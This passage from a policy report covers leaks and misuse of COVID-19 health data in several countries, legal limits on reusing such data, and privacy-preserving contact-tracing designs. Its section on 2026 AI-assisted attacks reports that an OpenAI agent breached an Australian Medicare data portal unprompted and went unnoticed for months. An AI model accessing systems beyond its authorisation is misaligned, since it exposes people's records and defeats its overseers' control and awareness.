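In late 2020, an employee of the Albert Einstein Hospital in São Paulo, which had joint projects with Brazil's health ministry, put a list of usernames and passwords on GitHub. They gave anyone who found them access to the ministry's COVID-19 databases. The newspaper O Estado de S.Paulo discovered the list, and The Brazilian Report (2020) relayed its findings. The passwords had been online for almost a month and exposed the data of more than 16 million people, including President Jair Bolsonaro and 17 state governors.

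MercoPress' *Major sanitary data leak in Brazil* (2020) called everyone whose data leaked an infected patient. The Brazilian Report described them as people who had taken tests, which fits better because Brazil had recorded only about 6 million cases by then, fewer than the number of people in the leak.

A week later the same newspaper found a larger exposure. For at least six months, developers had left the password to a government database in the source code of an official health ministry website, which any visitor's browser can display. ZDNET's *Data of 243 million Brazilians exposed online via website source code* puts the number of people affected at more than 243 million, which exceeds the country's population because the database also covered people who had died. In both cases reporters proved that outsiders could get in, but nobody has shown how many others did, and logging in with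 a valid password leaves less trace than a break-in.

Indonesia required travellers to use an app called eHAC (electronic Health Alert Card) to enter the country or take domestic flights. On 15 July 2021 researchers from vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, found the app's database on a server with no password. vpnMentor's *Indonesian Government’s Covid-19 App Accidentally Exposes Over 1 Million People* describes about 1.4 million records on some 1.3 million people. The records included passport and identity numbers, hotel addresses, relatives' details and test results, as well as information on 226 hospitals and clinics and the staff who created the accounts.

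The researchers wrote to the health ministry on 21 and 26 July. They also wrote to Indonesia's computer emergency team and Google, which hosted the server, but no one had answered by early August. On 22 August they contacted the national cyber agency, which replied the same day, and two days later the server was offline. The data had been open for at least 40 days after the discovery, and for an unknown time before it.

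The ministry played the problem down, although travellers' records were still on the server. An official quoted by Verdict said that the flaw seemed to be in an older version of the app that was no longer in use, and Ang, in *Around 1 million people potentially affected by suspected breach*, reported that the authorities pointed to a third party's system. The cyber agency's spokesman was more candid, admitting a potential exposure and thanking vpnMentor for the information, according to The Jakarta Post (2021).

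vpnMentor sells its readers on the need for privacy tools, and parts of its report are speculative. It suggested that intruders could have changed passengers' test results, which its researchers had not tried. The leak became public just as the government prepared to require PeduliLindungi, the app that later became SATUSEHAT and that now contained a new version of eHAC.

### Theft in Paris and ransomware in Lazio

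In September 2020, AP-HP, the public hospital group for Paris and its region, needed to send test results to the health insurer and regional health agencies for contact tracing. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the hospitals used a file-sharing service as a stopgap alongside SI-DEP, the national test database. In summer 2021, someone copied the files, which were still on the service. They covered 1.4 million people, nearly all of whom had taken a COVID-19 test in the Paris region in 2020.

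The French government's cybercrime help service, Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2021), prepared a complaint form for victims that lists names, dates of birth, social security numbers, contact details and test results.

Police arrested a 22-year-old computing student that October. He admitted the theft, and a judge placed him under formal investigation. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he opposed France's health pass and wanted to show how weak the hospitals' systems were. He denied knowing that the files contained personal information and said he had no plan to sell them. But he had put them on a download site in New Zealand, where other people could copy them.

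The attack on Lazio, the Italian region that includes Rome, did most of its damage by making data unavailable. On 1 August 2021 staff detected ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. PRP Channel reported that the region's data centre held health and personal data on about six million people and ran the vaccination network, and that the backups seemed unusable. SiliconANGLE's *Italian vaccine booking site taken offline in ransomware attack* (2021) reported that the booking site was still offline two days later, although people with appointments were vaccinated on time. Booking resumed after a few days, according to PRP Channel.

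Reports from the week of the attack traced the entry point to an employee, but they may be wrong in the details. Blitz Quotidiano mentioned someone working from home, and PRP Channel described a session that a worker at LAZIOcrea, the region's own technology company, had left logged in.

In March 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined LAZIOcrea €271,000 and the Lazio region €120,000 for inadequate security, according to Omniavis' *Attacco hacker ai sistemi informatici della Regione Lazio*. It also fined a local health authority in Rome €10,000 for reporting the breach late and documenting it poorly (GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Azienda sanitaria locale Roma 3*). The regulator could punish weak security without finding any resident who had lost money, something the Dutch claimants could not get a court to do.

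### Records offered for sale in China and India

On 10 August 2022 a hacker using the name XJP offered to sell the data of 48.5 million users of Shanghai's health code on a criminal forum. XJP asked for $4,850, then cut the price to $4,000 the same day. A free sample listed the names, phone numbers, identity numbers and code status of 47 people. Reporters reached 11 who confirmed they were in the sample, though two said their identity numbers were wrong, according to *Hacker offers to sell data of 48.5 million users* (Baptista, 2022).

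The confirmations make it likely that XJP had some real records. They don't confirm the total, which is about twice the city's population, although visitors also had to use the code. The city government did not immediately comment. A month earlier, another hacker had claimed to hold records on a billion Chinese citizens from the Shanghai police, whose database dashboard had reportedly been accessible online without a password for more than a year.

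India's CoWIN portal stores the details of everyone vaccinated against COVID-19 in the country. In June 2023 a Telegram bot began returning a person's CoWIN details when a user entered that person's phone number. The fact-checking site BOOM reported that The News Minute had used the bot to look up politicians from several parties, and that some of them confirmed their results were accurate. BOOM could not repeat the test because the bot was no longer available.

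The health ministry called the reports "mischievous" and "without any basis". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said that CoWIN did not appear to have suffered a direct breach and that the bot drew on a criminal's own database (Udayavani's *Govt refutes claims of CoWIN data breach; CERT-In reviews matter*). According to The News Minute (2023), the government believed that this database contained previously stolen data. That would explain how the bot worked, but not where the thief got the data. In June 2021 a group had claimed to hold the records of about 150 million people registered on CoWIN, and the government had dismissed that claim too.

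The ministry also argued that no bot could obtain a record without the one-time passcode that CoWIN sends to the vaccinated person's phone. But the ministry itself said, according to The Pioneer, that vaccinators could open personal records with their own logins. A stolen or shared login could explain the leak, though nobody has published evidence that one did.

Police arrested a man from Bihar and apprehended a juvenile within two weeks (Rediff's *Bihar man, teen arrested for CoWIN data leak via Telegram* (2023)). That December, opposition member Saket Gokhale asked in parliament for the results of the official investigations into four reported CoWIN leaks. Chandrasekhar listed the portal's security features in reply but gave no findings (India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *CERT-In Probes into Data Leaks* (2023)).

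The largest claimed leak concerns the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), which collected India's COVID-19 test data. In October 2023 the American security company Resecurity found Indian residents' records for sale, including Aadhaar national identity numbers (Resecurity's *PII Belonging to Indian Citizens, Including their Aadhaar IDs, Offered for Sale*). The Hindu reported that the sellers wanted $80,000 for 815 million people's details and named ICMR as their source.

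Officials checked 50 people from a sample of about 100,000 and found that their details matched, according to Scroll.in, citing the Indian Express. In December, Delhi police arrested four men who had met on a gaming platform and told investigators that they wanted quick money. Chandrasekhar had said in November that there was evidence of leaked ICMR data but that it had not been stolen. In a written answer on 8 December, he acknowledged only samples "claiming to be" from ICMR and did not address the figure of 815 million (India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Personal Data of Aadhar Registered Users* (2023)).

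A real sample makes the leak credible but does little to support the claimed total of 815 million people. India had carried out a little over 900 million COVID-19 tests, so that total would mean hardly anyone had been tested twice. The sellers may have counted rows as people, added records from elsewhere, or invented the number. The arrested men also claimed to have stolen data from the FBI, which may be another reason to doubt them.

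The asking prices for the Shanghai and Indian data were both about a hundredth of a cent per person, whereas the Dutch call-centre worker's customer paid €50 for one person's details. Buyers evidently pay far more for the address of someone they have chosen. Whole-population files are cheap enough for many small-time fraudsters to afford.

### Why emergency systems were exposed

Governments built or adapted these systems in weeks because every delay meant more infections, and they often kept the rushed versions. The GGD defended itself on this ground, writing that it had worked with what was available to prevent as much infection and illness as possible. The argument is strong for spring 2020 but weaker for January 2021. By then, tens of thousands of people had logins and, if Linders is right, some of them had been raising the alarm for months.

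Mass testing needed a large workforce. Staff who book tests by phone have to open the caller's record, and a rule that slowed each lookup would have lengthened the queue. But booking a test never requires a list of everyone tested, so the GGD could have removed the export button without slowing anyone down. It could also have checked the logs for staff who opened celebrities' files. These measures would not have stopped all misuse, since the 21-year-old in the Dutch case photographed his screen, as one of Schneier's readers had predicted staff could do. Without the export button, though, he would have been limited to what he could photograph.

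Outside partners gave still more people access. The Brazilian passwords leaked through a hospital that was helping the ministry, and a region-owned company ran Lazio's systems. Each partner needed some access, so one careless employee with a password could expose the data. Indonesian officials also blamed a third party, though the ministry had required travellers to hand over the data and they had trusted the ministry with it.

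Temporary copies caused as much trouble as permanent databases. AP-HP used its file service for a few weeks in September 2020, and the student took the files the following summer. If the hospitals had erased them after 28 days, as Western Australia's contractor did with most check-ins, he would have found almost nothing. The old eHAC database is a similar case, if the ministry was right that the app no longer used it.

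Central storage meant that a single mistake could expose a large number of records. In Brazil, one list of passwords gave access to 16 million records. Decentralised designs avoid this problem for contact logs, but they are much less suitable for test results and vaccination records, which health services need to store.

Developers leave passwords in code and servers open in ordinary years too, and the Shanghai police database was not set up for the pandemic. The pandemic added many more people to the records and gave many more staff and contractors access to them.

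### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Criminals can now search for such weaknesses much faster. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers are taking software that security teams built to test their own defences and running it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents. The agency, which titled its own post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), stressed that the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness and that the tools give them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools let them work faster, more persistently, at larger scale and at lower cost.

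Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. At that point experts had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws AI was uncovering (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency blamed years of buying "tech on the cheap" (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). On 1 December, it told all organisations that the progress of the leading models had changed the risks they face (NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

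Figures from Japan are consistent with this. *Double Trouble*, published by Nippon.com in November, reported that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was more than seven times higher in October. Observers think AI played a part in many of these breaches, but the number of reports cannot establish this. One attack on a shared supplier can also lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so the number of reports can exceed the number of attacks.

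In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without any criminal directing it. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age described the case in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach did not involve pandemic data, but the three-month delay resembles other failures to detect or act on leaks. Indonesia's ministry left vpnMentor's warnings unanswered for weeks, and UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings from a stranger.

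AI helps defenders too. Horne pointed out that companies now find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Those patches protect systems that someone still maintains, but they would not have prevented leaks from a year-old folder of test results that a hospital had forgotten to delete, or through a password that a developer had posted on a public website.

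## Legal limits on reuse

The exact wording of a legal limit matters because ministries, police forces and research groups generally try to stay within the law, although laws do little to stop thieves. Only the general rule of purpose limitation protected most pandemic records in Europe, but some governments wrote stricter laws for individual apps or datasets.

### How purpose limitation works

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", a principle called purpose limitation. Article 6(4) sets out the test for whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose.

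The test does not apply if the person consents or if EU or national law authorises the new use. Such a law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest, such as prosecuting crime. A government with a majority in parliament can usually pass such a law, so the rule limits the state least here.

Scientific research is also exempt from the test, as long as researchers apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the EDPB confirmed this in its 2026 guidelines on research and gave six factors for deciding whether a project counts as research.

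Health data also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The public-health exception, Article 9(2)(i), let governments gather test results without consent, but it requires a law with "suitable and specific measures", particularly professional secrecy, to protect people. It doesn't cover every later use of the results. According to the GDPR's preamble, processing health data in the public interest should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for other purposes.

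Suppose a regional health authority in the EU still holds positive COVID-19 test results from 2020. In 2026 it receives a request to link them to hospital records and train a model that predicts heart failure.

If the request comes from a university that will use pseudonymised records and publish its methods, the work is research and the authority can skip the compatibility test. The reuse is then lawful as long as an EU or national law allows research on health data under Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR.

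If a software company wanted the same records for the same model, but planned to keep its methods secret and sell the predictions to insurers, a regulator would probably not accept this as research. The authority would then have to apply the compatibility test, which the company would probably fail. People took COVID tests because they were ill or had been told to, and had no reason to expect an insurer to benefit. The company would need either their consent or a new law.

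Many real requests fall between these two cases. The GDPR's preamble counts privately funded research and technological development as research, so a company with ethical approval and a published protocol might get the data. But if the national parliament had banned every use of the tests except infection control, even the university would have to be refused.

### Australia's COVIDSafe statute

Australia's parliament passed a law of this kind for COVIDSafe, the national contact-tracing app. The government launched the app in April 2020 under an emergency health order that already made misuse of the data a crime, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department. On 15 May, the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* replaced the order and gave its protections a stronger legal basis.

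Section 94D made it a crime to collect, use or disclose the app's data except for a short list of purposes. State and territory health staff could use the data to trace contacts, and the federal body that ran the database could use it to support that work and keep the system secure. The privacy commissioner could use the data for oversight, and investigators could use it to prosecute breaches of the Act itself. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine of 300 penalty units (A$63,000 at the time), or both. Singapore's 2021 amendment set a maximum prison term of two years.

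The list did not include research. The database's administrator could produce only one statistic from the data, the total number of registrations. The health minister had to leave app data out of the reports to parliament on how well the app worked.

**Use in court.** Two clauses together almost barred the data from court, though no clause did so expressly. Giving the data to a detective or a lawyer was a crime because it was not on the list of permitted disclosures. Section 94ZD overrode any other Australian law that would have allowed it, such as a power to issue warrants, unless a later Act expressly set the ban aside. Western Australia's police commissioner found no express ban of this kind for SafeWA.

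Section 94H made it a crime to require anyone to install the app. An employer could not dismiss a worker for refusing, and a shop could not turn a customer away or charge them more. Uploading a phone's log to the central database needed the user's consent. In Singapore, by contrast, people eventually needed TraceTogether to enter workplaces and schools.

Section 94Q classed all COVIDSafe data about an individual as personal information, so nobody could avoid the rules by calling a coded log anonymous or de-identified, as the people behind Foresight did with GP records. Any breach by the database's administrator or a health authority had to be reported to the commissioner, whether or not it seemed likely to cause harm.

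**Deletion.** The administrator had to take reasonable steps to keep logs on phones for no more than 21 days, and had to delete a user's registration details on request. Once the minister ended the programme, the administrator had to stop collecting data, erase the central database as soon as reasonably practicable, and tell the commissioner and the users.

The Act barred police and intelligence agencies from running the database. The health minister and the privacy commissioner each had to report on the system every six months.

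The Act still had gaps. It did not protect what a tracer learned by phoning a contact, because its definition of app data excluded information that tracers got from other sources. It also allowed incidental collection if the collector promptly deleted the data and did not use them, and intelligence agencies lawfully held some data this way. And it covered only COVIDSafe, so detectives investigating the shooting at the Perth race meeting could lawfully get the venue's SafeWA check-in list but not the COVIDSafe logs of people in the same crowd.

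### How the statute worked in practice

The privacy commissioner, Angelene Falk, concluded that the protections had been effective, according to her office, OAIC. OAIC separately checked the deletion duty in *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022) and found that the health department had deleted the app data. This is better evidence than Singapore's announcement of its own deletion, because an outside regulator checked.

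An audit of how state and territory health authorities controlled access to COVIDSafe data led to 20 recommendations, according to OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (2022). The minister's first report to parliament was late and covered two six-month periods. The department had released a draft evaluation a week earlier, but only because of a freedom of information request, according to iTnews' *Govt concedes COVIDSafe app 'rarely used' in overdue report*. The Act set no penalty for late reports, although it set prison terms for misusing data.

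The absence of known misuse is also weak evidence that the ban worked. Of 7,418,328 registrations in the first year or so, only 779 led to an infected user uploading a log. State and territory officials did not open the portal in the final reporting period, according to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023). The database held contact details for millions of people, but police have easier ways to find a phone number. Nobody knows whether the ban would have held if the logs had been as useful to detectives as SafeWA's.

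The statute was also meant to encourage people to use the app, but the app found hardly any new cases, and legal protection did not make up for that. Fewer than 250,000 of the registrations came in the second six months.

### Contact-tracing laws in American states

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Its health privacy rules apply mainly to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and let them give records to police in some circumstances, for example under a court order. A few states therefore wrote their own rules for contact tracing.

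New York's legislature passed a law in 2020 that bars contact tracers from giving their information to police or immigration authorities. The law also generally keeps the information, and evidence derived from it, out of court. Kansas made taking part in contact tracing voluntary, banned the use of phone location data for it, and required officials to destroy the information once it was no longer needed for tracing.

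These laws cover the interview notes that Australia's statute left out. New York's also addresses the fear that a contact tracer's notes will reach immigration officers. Comer and colleagues found writers who thought immigrant communities had good reason to be wary of pandemic surveillance, and someone with this fear is unlikely to name the people they live with. But a state law applies only within the state, and it does not prevent a federal agency from buying location data from a broker, as the CDC did.

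### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power, or requires officials to delete data, by a set date or after a set event. The EU Digital COVID Certificate showed that a traveller had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered. The regulation behind it had a sunset clause that limited it to one year from 1 July 2021. EU legislators extended it once, and it expired on 30 June 2023. Border officials and airlines could check a certificate but could not keep the data.

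If a program has a fixed end date, those who want to continue it have to win another vote. COVIDSafe was to end when the health minister was satisfied that the app was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective. By mid-2021 people rarely used it, according to the government's own figures, yet it ran until a new government ended it more than a year later. Ministers seldom want to declare their own project a failure, so a condition like this should be combined with a fixed end date.

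Technology and data can remain after the legal measures behind them expire. The duty to issue and accept the COVID certificate ended when the certificate expired, but the World Health Organization (WHO) took over the technology in 2023 for a permanent global system of health certificates. In England, the emergency notice on sharing patient information expired in 2022, but the pandemic GP records remained.

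Australia's statute dealt with the data before its main provisions lapsed on 14 November 2022, 90 days after the programme closed. The special offences lapsed at the same time. The commissioner kept her powers over earlier matters, but only ordinary privacy law would protect a forgotten copy of the data found today.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's Regulation 2025/327 creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a common system for sharing health records. It will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to reuse records from across the EU. Hospitals and other holders will have to supply them. The duty covers electronic health records, disease registries, genetic data and data from wellness apps, among others. Businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, which could include many family doctors, are exempt unless a country decides otherwise.

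Each member state must set up a health data access body to decide on applications. Permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, teaching and scientific research. Research includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", so a developer can apply for records to build an AI model. Only public bodies, or contractors acting for them, can get data for public health monitoring, policymaking and official statistics.

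The regulation bans users from

- making decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data
- using the data in job offers, or to refuse or raise the price of insurance or credit
- advertising and marketing
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco or weapons
- anything that conflicts with ethical rules in national law.

Criminal investigation is not a permitted purpose, so police could not get a permit for it. But these articles do not stop them from using national law to demand records directly from a hospital.

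The insurance ban applies to data obtained through a permit, so it may also fail to cover an insurer that buys a model trained on that data and enters an applicant's own records into it. The model's developer might still have broken the ban on products that harm individuals, but regulators will have to decide that.

Access bodies must supply anonymised data unless the applicant shows that only pseudonymised data will do. Users may see pseudonymised data only inside a secure environment. Users who try to re-identify anyone, take personal data out of the environment or use it for a banned purpose face fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each country can decide whether its own public bodies are liable to fines, which is odd given how often governments reused pandemic data.

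Everything that users publish or take out must be anonymous. If regulators treat an AI model's weights as output, this rule would be hard to meet, because developers can't yet prove that a finished model contains no patient's details.

The system would make a project like Foresight much more visible. Access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them, and permits and refusals within 30 working days. Doctors' groups could learn about such a model from these notices instead of from its launch publicity.

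Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but opting out does not affect permits already issued. If an access body issues a ten-year permit in 2029 and a patient opts out in 2030, the permit holder can keep using that patient's record until 2039, or until 2049 if the body extends the permit once. Countries can pass laws that override opt-outs for public health bodies, official statistics and important research if there is no other timely way to get the data.

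The rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts. The duty is not limited to records made after those dates, so infection registers from 2020 could fall within it if authorities still hold them. Member states may add stricter safeguards for genetic, wellness and biobank data, but the clause that allows this does not mention ordinary medical records or infection registers.

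### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR itself may change before then. Member states settled their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

The member states want a new article that expressly lets organisations process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. Many developers already rely on this ground, but its legality is disputed. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the talks, said the package would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). But the privacy campaign group noyb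 called the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026), and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that it would come at the expense of data protection.

The criticism applies more to social media posts than to pandemic records. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when carrying out official tasks, so a health ministry could not use the new article to justify releasing its files. Processing health data also requires an Article 9 exception. The European Commission's original proposal included one for AI, but it was meant for sensitive data that end up in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer who deliberately trained a model on medical histories would need a different exception.

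The proposed definition of scientific research matters more for pandemic data, since the GDPR already treats reuse for research as compatible with the original purpose of collection. The Commission would state explicitly that such reuse is automatically compatible, according to Mondaq's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026) notes that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions, so a definition in the GDPR could also influence other fields, such as copyright.

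A draft that the Council of the EU discussed earlier in the talks defined research by its method, ethical standards, transparency and whether others can verify the results. The software company with secret methods would struggle to meet that definition. The Council's drafters added that reuse for research must still respect purpose limitation and the usual safeguards (Council of the EU (2026)). Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutes, welcomed the progress but asked legislators to define research by how people do it, not by its expected contribution to innovation (Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*). That would protect basic research and make it harder for a company to win the exemption just by promising a useful product.

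### India's epidemic exemption

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 generally requires consent to process personal data, but section 7 lists "legitimate uses" that do not need it. These include providing medical treatment or health services during an epidemic, an outbreak or another threat to public health. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) cover these uses in a chapter of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that also discusses a constitutional challenge to the Act.

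An epidemic exemption is reasonable in itself, and the GDPR has one too. But India's Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's compatibility test for later uses, and it exempts the state from the duty to erase data that have served their purpose. Another of the Act's legitimate uses lets the state provide benefits, services or licences using data from official databases that the government has designated. A vaccination register built under the epidemic exemption could therefore be kept and used for other programmes without the consent of the people in it. Keeping the data also leaves them exposed to leaks like those attributed to CoWIN and the Indian Council of Medical Research.

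### International standards

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, set out how governments may restrict the treaty's rights. A restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, be strictly necessary and be no harsher than it has to be. Health measures must specifically aim to prevent disease or injury or to care for the sick.

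Zhengzhou's red codes for bank customers would fail that last test. But the principles are expert guidance, and no court can enforce them directly. The treaty behind them has had more practical use, as Australia's parliament named the treaty's privacy article as one of the constitutional grounds for the COVIDSafe statute.

Article 45 of the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, comes closer to a purpose limit for pandemic data. Governments may process personal data where this is essential for managing a public health risk, but they must not further process it in a way incompatible with that purpose, collect more than they need or keep it longer than necessary. But the article mainly covers health information that countries receive from one another or from WHO, so it does little to protect a test result that never leaves its own country. Patients also cannot sue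 under it.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted by the World Health Assembly in May 2025, adds little to the legal limits on reusing health data. Its detailed provisions on sharing cover pathogen samples and their genetic sequences, which help laboratories develop vaccines. It has no detailed rules on patients' records or location data. When the assembly adopted the agreement, countries still had to agree on an annex on pathogen sharing before any of them could sign.

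### What researchers recommended and what became law

Comer and colleagues collected the principles that many writers proposed for digital surveillance during the pandemic's first year. Most of this literature was argument, and only 24 of the 147 peer-reviewed publications were empirical studies. Comer and colleagues note that discussion of function creep was largely speculative, drawing on earlier emergencies such as the aftermath of the 11 September attacks. The Perth, Mainz and Zhengzhou cases later showed that concern about function creep was justified.

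Many of the principles have since appeared in binding law somewhere, though rarely all in one place.

| Recommendation | Binding example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tools must work | Australia's minister had to end COVIDSafe once satisfied that it was no longer likely to be effective | The minister was the judge |
| Harm in proportion to the threat | An EU or national law that authorises an incompatible use must be necessary and proportionate | Courts often rule late; Israel's narrowed phone tracking after most of a year |
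| Transparency | EHDS access bodies must publish applications, permits and refusals | Starts in 2029 |
| An end date | EU COVID certificate | The technology outlived it |
| Genuine consent | COVIDSafe and Kansas's tracing law | Elsewhere, many apps were compulsory |
| Use only for public health | COVIDSafe; New York's tracing law, as far as police are concerned | Each covers one kind of data |
| Accountability | Prison terms in Australia and Singapore; EHDS fines | Countries may spare their public bodies from EHDS fines |
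| Public involvement | EHDS access bodies must cooperate with patient representatives | Patients have no vote on permits |

Purpose limitation has the strongest legal backing, and public involvement has the weakest. Proportionality is the hardest to write into a rule, but it covers harms that purpose limitation misses. South Korea's authorities sent phone alerts so detailed that others could identify infected people, some of whom, including gay and transgender people, faced discrimination as a result. The alerts served the purpose for which officials had collected the data, so a rule against new purposes would not have stopped them.

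### Do strict limits delay research?

*Pandemic Privacy* (Ballard, Cutinha and Parsons, 2021), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found that privacy law had not held back Canada's response to COVID-19. Canadian governments sometimes suggested that it had, which is a version of the main objection to strict limits, that people die while researchers wait for permission. The report found that health and emergency laws already let officials collect and share personal information in a crisis, and that the delays came from poor policies and a weak capacity to handle data. Officials had made the same complaint about privacy law after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and it had proved groundless then too.

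The paper also warned that a government that blames privacy law for its own slowness may weaken the law without getting any faster. In 2020, Canada's government introduced a privacy bill that would have let companies use and share personal information for "socially beneficial" purposes without consent. The bill lapsed when an election was called.

This answers the objection for emergencies, at least in countries with similar laws. The RECOVERY trial also supports this answer, since it kept to the terms on which it collected its data and still had its first major result within about three months. The answer is weaker for research on other diseases after the emergency. The deliberate COVID-only limit on England's GP records kept researchers from using them to study cancer or dementia, and COVIDSafe's statute deliberately barred research of any kind.

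Procedure can also delay research that the law supports. Under the EHDS, an access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the holder has three months to supply the data, and the access body has another two to make them available. The total is eight months, or 14 if both the access body and the holder use their extensions. Public health bodies get a decision within two months, but the other deadlines are the same, so their total is seven months. These are upper limits, and a well-staffed access body could move much faster. If a public health body waited the full seven months in a new pandemic, its data would arrive more than twice as late as RECOVERY's first major result did.

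## Technical and institutional safeguards

A legal ban works only if the people who hold the data obey it, and the health office in Mainz did not when it gave the police a list. Engineers can design systems that never create such a list, and the bodies that hold health records can let researchers analyse them without handing them over. Each safeguard prevents only some harms, and a system that keeps thieves out may still allow a new use that patients never agreed to.

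### Exposure notification without a central list

A group of academics, mostly in Europe, published a design for contact-tracing apps called DP-3T in April 2020. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer et al., 2020) described a fuller version that May. Apple and Google built a similar system into their phone software, and national apps in Finland, England and Wales, among others, used it. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) gives the details.

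1. Each day Anna's phone generates a new random key. It keeps the keys for the past 14 days.
2. From the day's key, the phone computes 144 identifiers, one for every ten minutes, and broadcasts the current one over Bluetooth. Without the key, nobody can tell that two of these identifiers came from the same phone.
3. Ben's phone stores the identifiers it receives, along with the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance.
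4. Anna tests positive. If she agrees, her phone uploads the keys for the days when she may have been infectious. The keys of people who never test positive stay on their phones.
5. Every participating phone regularly downloads the list of uploaded keys. Ben's phone recomputes the 144 identifiers from each key and looks for them in its own log. It finds the ones from the train, estimates how close Anna was and for how long, and warns Ben if the risk was high enough.

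Ben's phone accepts a match only if it received the identifier within two hours of the time for which Anna's phone had computed it. This makes it harder to cause false alarms by recording her identifiers and rebroadcasting them elsewhere.

Troncoso and colleagues designed their contact-tracing system on the assumption that somebody might seize its server. Detectives who did so would find random keys from people who had tested positive, with no names, places or contacts. By contrast, the server for TraceTogether, Singapore's app, created the identifiers that phones broadcast and linked them to a permanent code for each user, so it could turn an infected person's uploaded log into a list of people. Anyone with the server's keys could also work out whose phone had broadcast an identifier, which would let police trace a person from identifiers they had recorded themselves.

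If the police seized both Anna's and Ben's phones and extracted the stored data, they could still, in principle, check whether the two had been near each other in the past fortnight. But they would have to suspect both people already, so they could not use the system to find unknown witnesses. An upload also briefly reveals the phone's internet address to the server. Google's specification forbids the server's operator to keep such details, but the encryption does not enforce this rule.

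Infected users have less protection than their contacts. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a critique of the early DP-3T design, objected that it revealed too much about them to the public. In the simplest version, a phone computed each day's key from the previous day's, so one uploaded key let anyone link all of that person's broadcasts from that day on. Someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town could follow an infected person between them, and a camera beside a receiver might show who it was. Apple and Google used an unrelated key each day, which limits the linking to 24 hours. The DP-3T group also published a version that prevents the linking but requires larger downloads.

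No design can hide everything. If Ben met only one person all week and his phone warns him, he knows who was infected.

### Venue check-ins and the blocked update

The police in Perth and Mainz used venue records, which Bluetooth apps do not replace. Visitors using the app for England and Wales scanned a QR code at the door, and their phones stored the record of the visit. If local authorities later flagged the venue, each phone checked its own history and warned its owner of any match. The health service therefore had no list of visitors like SafeWA's list of 2,439 race-goers.

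The health service originally wanted a central database because it would have allowed more analysis. It gave up the idea in 2020 after its first app kept going to sleep in the background, a problem that only Apple and Google could fix. In April 2021 it tried to release an update encouraging infected users to upload their venue histories, so that alerts could go out without waiting for local officials. Meyer (2021) reports in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles* that the two companies blocked the update because they do not allow apps that use their system to collect location data.

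The update had a public health purpose and might have warned people sooner. It would also have created a new central record of people's movements, drawn from an app that millions had installed on different terms. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, welcomed the block but said the companies' power over a government should also cause concern. The block covered only apps built on the companies' system, so a government could avoid their rules by asking people to install a second app. Scotland already ran a separate check-in app that could share visit histories.

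### What health staff lost and what the app achieved

The DP-3T group deliberately left out three functions that officials might have wanted: checking that infected people stayed at home, finding places where infections clustered, and supplying data for research.

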